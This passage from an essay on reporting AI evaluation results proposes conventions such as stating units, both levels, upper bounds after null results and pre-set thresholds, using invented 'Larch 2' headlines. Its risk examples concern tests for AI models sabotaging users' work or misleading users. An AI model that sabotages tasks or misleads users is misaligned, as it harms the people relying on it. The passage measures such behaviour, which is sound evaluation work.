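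For dangerous capabilities, the main standard is STREAM, a checklist of 28 items for tests of chemical and biological knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to state which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out, how many times they ran the test, how human experts scored, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the checklist to reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind published before it existed. Every report failed the same seven criteria, including the one that calls for concrete conditions under which the company would abandon its conclusion.

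One of their cases shows how a missing detail can hide an effect. OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, the same as the older o1. OpenAI had used an easier version in which each question has a single right option. When the test's makers used their recommended version, in which a model must pick out every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's report would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology troubleshooting.

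*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers uplift trials, which STREAM does not. Its 33 guidelines come closest to treating effect size as a separate topic. Under these guidelines, researchers should report the effect in both its original units and standardized form, show the range of individual effects, and decide before the analysis how large an effect must be to matter in practice. The guidelines also cite evidence that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the original size, so readers should be cautious about the first trial of any AI model. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

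#### What medicine has tested

Medicine has longer experience with short summaries for people making decisions. A drug facts box is a small table that gives the chances of benefit and harm with and without a drug. A summary-of-findings table gives similar information for a review of many studies and rates how certain the evidence is.

Trevena and colleagues describe trials of decision aids, a broader group of materials that help patients choose a treatment or test. Five trials of aids about screening measured how accurately people understood their risk, and four found an improvement. But none of the trials compared one format with another, and the three aids that Trevena and colleagues could obtain all presented their numbers differently. The trials are good evidence for giving patients numbers, but they can't show which format is best.

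Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, propose an "AI nutrition label" to summarize how a model affects its users. They argue that parents, teachers and policymakers are unlikely to consult leaderboards or technical papers. Experts have checked the benchmark's simulated conversations and scoring, but those checks don't show whether parents would understand the label.

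### Thirteen conventions

The table lists conventions that would fill the gaps. "Direct" evidence means experiments tested the convention on readers, and "indirect" means they tested something similar. "Reasoning" means the support comes from arithmetic or documented misreadings. None of the experiments used a report of an AI evaluation, so even the direct evidence comes from other fields.

| Convention | Error it targets | Evidence |
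|---|---|---|
| **All results** | | |
| Say what the number counts, and per what | Unit | Indirect |
| Give both levels before any ratio | Unit, expectation | Direct, with some mixed results |
| Show outcome variability beside the interval | Unit | Direct, including experts |
| Add a familiar comparison | Scale | Direct, but from few experiments |
| Publish forecasts collected before the result | Expectation | Indirect |
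| **Capability results** | | |
| State the success level | Decision | Reasoning |
| State the number of tries | Unit | Reasoning |
| State the task domain | Decision | Indirect |
| Say whether equal steps are comparable | Scale | Reasoning |
| **Risk results** | | |
| Say how testers chose the scenario | Decision | Reasoning |
| Give the exposure needed to estimate harm | Decision | Indirect |
| Give the upper bound after a null result | Decision | Indirect |
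| Fix the decision threshold in advance | Decision | Reasoning |

### Conventions for every result

Readers who don't know what a rate is "per" will assume an answer. Trevena and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells patients that an antidepressant carries a 30–50% chance of sexual problems. The doctor means that 30–50% of patients will have them, but some patients think they will have problems in 30% of their own sexual encounters.

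ImpactBench results can be misread in a similar way. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that ten leading models avoided harms in only 53.1% of evaluations. A parent could easily take this to mean that AI harms people in nearly half of all conversations. But the evaluations were simulated conversations, each built around a particular behaviour chosen for testing, so the figure is weak evidence of how often that behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The phrase "in 53% of simulated conversations designed to test for harm" is longer but much harder to misread.

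Giving both levels saves readers from guessing the baseline. A report can state the first level and then the change in the same units. Trevena and colleagues describe a version of this in the drug facts box, which gives the starting risk and then uses phrases such as "5 more women get…" For an AI model, this might read, "The old model misled users in 20 of every 10,000 test conversations. The new one misled users in 10 fewer." A developer can then add that the rate halved. Putting the ratio last is a precaution, since the experiments compared formats, not the order of figures.

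One plain sentence is probably enough to convey how much outcomes vary. In the boulder experiments, telling people that they would win 57 times out of 100 roughly halved their errors, and adding a second explanation didn't help further. An uplift trial could report how often a random person with the AI model outscored a random person without it. For a benchmark, the equivalent is the number of questions that only one of the two models got right.

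#### Comparisons and forecasts

Researchers usually put an effect in context by labeling it. Under Cohen's guidelines, a standardized effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Critics object that such labels ignore differences between fields and studies. As an alternative for research on how people use computers, Ortloff, Martius and colleagues (2025), in *Small, Medium, Large?*, extracted statistics from 1,692 papers and charted the range of effect sizes in each of 12 research areas, so that researchers can compare new results with earlier ones.

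AI evaluators could report a new model's gain beside the gains of the last few releases. If a model gains 10 points on a test where its four predecessors gained 3, 6, 4 and 5, readers can see that the gain is unusually large without knowing anything about the test. The comparison also gives them a better idea of what to expect from the next release. It works only if the testers used the same version of the test for every model, and it becomes misleading as scores approach the maximum.

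Publishing forecasts is a more direct way to target expectation errors. Testers would ask a group of informed people to predict the result, then print the median and range of the predictions beside the measured value. METR's first developer trial did this, as did the eight-week laboratory trial of biology novices. In both trials, the forecasters had expected too much, which readers could not have learned from the result alone. A dated forecast also protects against hindsight bias, because nobody has to remember what they expected. But no experiment appears to have tested whether readers judge an effect more accurately when they see what others expected, so this convention has weaker support than the other four.

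### Conventions for capability results

A report can state the success level, the number of tries and the task domain in a single phrase, such as "solves 70% of short Python bug fixes on the first try". A time horizon needs a similar phrase, such as "50% success on software tasks that take skilled people four hours". These phrases take almost no effort to add. Nobody has measured how many misreadings they would prevent, but without them some readers will assume a different success level or a wider range of tasks.

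Testers often don't know whether equal score gains at different points on the scale are comparable, which makes this harder to explain to readers. An example would probably help more than a warning that "ten points near the top may differ from ten points near the bottom", which is true but not very useful. Testers could print one question that both models answered correctly and one that only the newer model did, so that readers can see what the gain consists of.

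None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave an example question, though an example is especially useful when a test is private. Anthropic described one set of 33 questions as testing knowledge of biological weapons, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a series of steps. Developers have reason to keep such questions private, since a published question may end up in training data or help an attacker. Reed and colleagues think that publishing a single example, with dangerous details removed, would preserve most of the benefits of secrecy.

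### Conventions for risk results

A misbehaviour rate means little unless readers know how the testers developed the scenario. Testers should say whether they wrote the scenario before seeing the model or kept revising it until the model misbehaved, and roughly how many versions they tried.

A safety report should give the number of scenarios as well as the total number of runs, because runs of the same scenario may not be independent. Krishnamachari warns students against pseudoreplication, which means counting observations as independent when they are not. A student who simulates a million packets in one run of a network has done only one experiment, so a confidence interval based on a million observations will be far too narrow.

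Exposure is the figure that developers are best placed to provide, because they know roughly how many conversations their models have and can estimate how many resemble the test. Where they can't make that estimate, they could at least say so, which would stop readers from multiplying the test rate by the total number of users. Officials in Toma and Bell's experiment judged programmes more consistently when they saw a cost per person, and reporting expected failures per week might help readers in a similar way.

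After a null result, the upper bound takes one line of arithmetic and would help officials to give sample size its proper weight.

If a developer decides what counts as a worrying result only after the test, almost any result can look acceptable. Fixing a threshold in advance protects readers from this, and STREAM and the guidelines for trials both call for it. A dated public record would let outsiders check that the threshold was set before the test.

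### Two headlines, before and after

Krishnamachari uses a computer-scheduling example to show how much a fuller sentence can add. The weak version of the result is that one method "improves mean latency by 60%". The strong version includes the number of runs, the range of conditions, and where the advantage shrinks. The same approach works for news about AI, as in the two invented examples below.

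The first is about a capability:

> **New AI model halves legal mistakes**

Here is a fuller version, with a short summary below the headline:

> **AI model finds every error in 90% of test leases, up from 80%**
>
> Larch 2 found every planted error in 360 of 400 short English leases on its first try. Its predecessor did so in 320. The 95% confidence interval for the gain is 6 to 14 percentage points. Only Larch 2 succeeded on 52 of the leases, and only its predecessor on 12. When Larch 2 had to succeed on five tries in a row, its score fell to 74%. Lawyers with an hour per lease scored 88%. Before the test, outside forecasters expected Larch 2 to score 86%.

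The original headline is wrong in two ways that a reader couldn't detect. First, the number of leases in which the model missed something halved, from 80 to 40, but the number of mistakes could have fallen by more or less than half, depending on how many the model missed in each lease. Second, "legal" covers far more than short leases.

A law firm that replaced the old model would gain 52 correct leases and lose 12, a breakdown the confidence interval doesn't give. The firm might want to know what was special about those 12. The score of 74% matters to a firm that plans to use the model without checking its work. Readers still can't tell from the summary whether the last ten points were harder to gain than the ten before, which would take a few example leases to illustrate.

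The second headline is about a risk:

> **Safety tests find no sabotage by new AI model**

The fuller version leads to a different conclusion:

> **No sabotage in 600 tests, but developer's own limit required 3,000**
>
> Larch 2 never sabotaged its user's work in 30 scenarios, which testers ran 20 times each. They wrote the scenarios before they had access to the model and did not revise them. The result is compatible with sabotage in up to 0.5% of such tasks. The developer expects about 2 million similar tasks a week, so up to 10,000 a week could involve sabotage. Before the tests, the developer promised to delay the release unless it could rule out a rate above 0.1%, which would take about 3,000 runs without sabotage.

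The developer ran only a fifth of the tests it needed, so it has not met its own condition for release, even though nothing in the original headline is false. A reader needs both the number of runs and the threshold to discover this.

Even the fuller version may be too reassuring, because the 0.5% bound treats all 600 runs as independent. If the model behaves the same way every time it meets a given scenario, the testers have only 30 independent observations, and sabotage could occur in nearly 10% of scenarios like these. To lower that figure, the testers would need more scenarios, since running the same 30 a hundred times each would not change it.

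The 10,000 is an upper bound on the number of failures, and the true number could be far lower, even zero. It also doesn't measure how many failures users would catch or how much damage the rest would do.

### Objections

#### Nobody will read the extra text

Each summary above adds about 90 words to a headline of fewer than ten. The policy staff Reuel and colleagues interviewed were already short of time, and journalists have limited space.

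Extra information about a study may not give readers a deeper understanding, even when they see it. In an experiment at the Danish science news site Videnskab.dk, Løvlie, Waagstein and Hyldgård (2022, *How trustworthy is this research?*) designed an indicator that showed readers how strong the evidence behind a health story was. It had some success in helping readers recognise whether a study had been peer reviewed, but was less successful at deepening their understanding. Løvlie and colleagues suggest that similar tools might work better for journalists than for their audience.

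It seems sensible to divide the information by audience. The headline needs both levels and the name of the task. The short summary belongs in the press release and on the opening page of the report, where journalists and officials' advisers will look for it. Settings, question-level results and grading rules can go in a shared database for specialists. A journalist may still copy the most dramatic number from the summary and ignore the rest.

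#### Developers will choose flattering comparisons

If a convention requires a comparison, developers can still mislead readers through their choice of what to compare against. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies have sometimes compared their models with outdated scores from competitors. The Google DeepMind report that Reed and colleagues examined compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look somewhat better than its predecessors. Adding human experts' scores showed that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the others, which is far more informative for judging danger.

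Developers would have less freedom if they had to name their comparisons before running the test. A reasonable minimum is the previous model, the strongest competing model and, where possible, people who do the work for a living. Krishnamachari also advises researchers to choose one main measure in advance, report the secondary ones whether or not they look good, and say where the method does not help.

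Rules like these work only if somebody checks that developers follow them. Evaluation Cards shows readers what a developer left out, but it gives no grades or pass mark. Reuel and colleagues worry that developers may still present a complete record as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that they filled in the form. Experience in medicine is moderately encouraging. Ortloff and colleagues cite evidence that journals endorsing CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials, publish more complete reports than other journals, although problems remain.

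#### Published forecasts will become anchors

Readers who see a forecast of 86% may anchor on it, even if the forecasters knew nothing useful. Developers could exploit this by publishing a low forecast to make a new model's score look impressive, or a high forecast of misbehaviour to make a bad result look reassuring.

Having outsiders make the forecasts would remove the easiest form of manipulation, and METR's first developer trial showed that testers can pay outside forecasters for accuracy. Printing the result before the forecast might weaken the anchor, though this is untested. Reporting the range of forecasts is better than reporting a single number, because if half of the forecasters said 70% and half said 95%, readers who saw only the median could mistake it for a consensus.

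The forecast anchors readers, but if a report leaves it out, they will anchor on the last number they saw, which may be a rumour on social media or a two-year-old score.

#### Familiar comparisons mislead

A familiar comparison helps readers because they already know something about it, but that knowledge also misleads them. For example, if a model scores as high as a lawyer on a test of leases, many readers will imagine it doing the rest of a lawyer's job.

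Comparisons with experts can also be unfair in ways that readers may miss. In Reed and colleagues' chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the experts' virology scores came from the harder version of the test and the model's score came from the easier one. They disclose this in a caption, but a reader who missed it would think the model was further ahead of the experts than the evidence shows.

The safest comparisons match only the quantity being measured. Saying that one model beats another about as often as a 16-year-old girl is taller than a 15-year-old conveys a probability and implies nothing else about the models. Calling a model "expert-level", however, can lead readers to assume it has an expert's other abilities. Evaluators who compare a model with people should say who the people were, how long they had and whether they took the same test.

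#### What works in medicine may fail for AI

This is the most serious objection, because nearly all the evidence comes from outside AI. If a drug prevents two deaths per 100 patients, readers know what a death is and can decide how much preventing two matters. But two more correct answers per 100 questions could be important or trivial, depending on which questions the testers chose. Reporting both levels fixes the unit error in both cases, but it doesn't fix the scale error in the second.

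Baselines also change much faster in AI than in medicine. A patient's risk of a heart attack is about the same this year as last, so a facts box stays useful for a long time. The previous model's score may be out of date within weeks, and a summary that compares a new model with it soon needs revising.

The medical evidence should therefore apply best to uplift and misbehaviour rates, which are based on counts of people or conversations much as trial results are based on counts of patients, and worst to capability indexes, where neither the level nor the difference has a natural meaning. For an index, a comparison with the gains of recent models is probably more useful than both levels and a ratio.

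Researchers could test these conventions cheaply by showing half of a group of officials the original Larch 2 headlines and the other half the fuller versions. Each person would then estimate how many of another 400 leases the model would get right, and say whether the developer had met its promise on sabotage. The researchers could check the estimates against a reasonable range and the answers about sabotage against the correct one. Until someone runs such an experiment, the conventions are well-informed guesses about what readers need.

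### Where the conventions conflict

Some of the conventions conflict. Trevena and colleagues advise using the same denominator throughout a document, but they report that people find small denominators such as 100 easier than large ones such as 10,000. A report that covers both a 90% success rate and a misbehaviour rate of 3 in 10,000 can't follow both pieces of advice. The better compromise is to keep the denominator the same within each comparison and let it differ between comparisons, because few readers need to compare a success rate with a misbehaviour rate.

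Thresholds make it harder to get readers to think about effect size, because two almost identical models can fall on opposite sides of one. The guidelines for trials advise researchers to describe evidence as weaker or stronger instead of "significant" or "non-significant", and the same reasoning applies here. A report should print the measured value and its upper bound beside the threshold, so that readers can see when a result is close to it.

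Publishing an example question or a detailed scenario helps readers judge a result, but may also help someone misuse the model. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from it in the report. Readers, who can't see those details, then have to trust that body's judgment of how large the danger is.

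Showing two ranges side by side can confuse readers. A chart with both a confidence interval and the spread of individual outcomes is accurate, and the experts Zhang and colleagues tested judged effects better when they saw both. But for a general audience, it is simpler to give the interval as a range and the variability as a count of cases.

### If only three fit

A headline and one sentence have room for about three of the conventions. The best three are stating what the number counts and per what, giving both levels, and showing how often the difference appears in individual cases. Readers need the first to understand the other two, which have the strongest experimental support and are hard to fake without stating something false.

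When a test finds no failures, there is no difference between cases to show, so the report should give an upper bound on the failure rate instead. Without that bound, readers can't tell whether the test was thorough or cursory.

This choice leaves out forecasts, even though mistaken expectations cause many of the errors. Both levels partly make up for that, because readers who can see the effect size don't have to imagine it, and the previous model's score is a better basis for comparison than a vague memory of the news. Forecasts take more effort to collect, are easier to manipulate and have less evidence behind them, but they should be the first addition when there is more room.

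A report on the lease test can follow all three conventions in one sentence: "Larch 2 found every planted error in 360 of 400 leases, up from 320, succeeding on 52 that its predecessor failed and failing on 12 that its predecessor got right."
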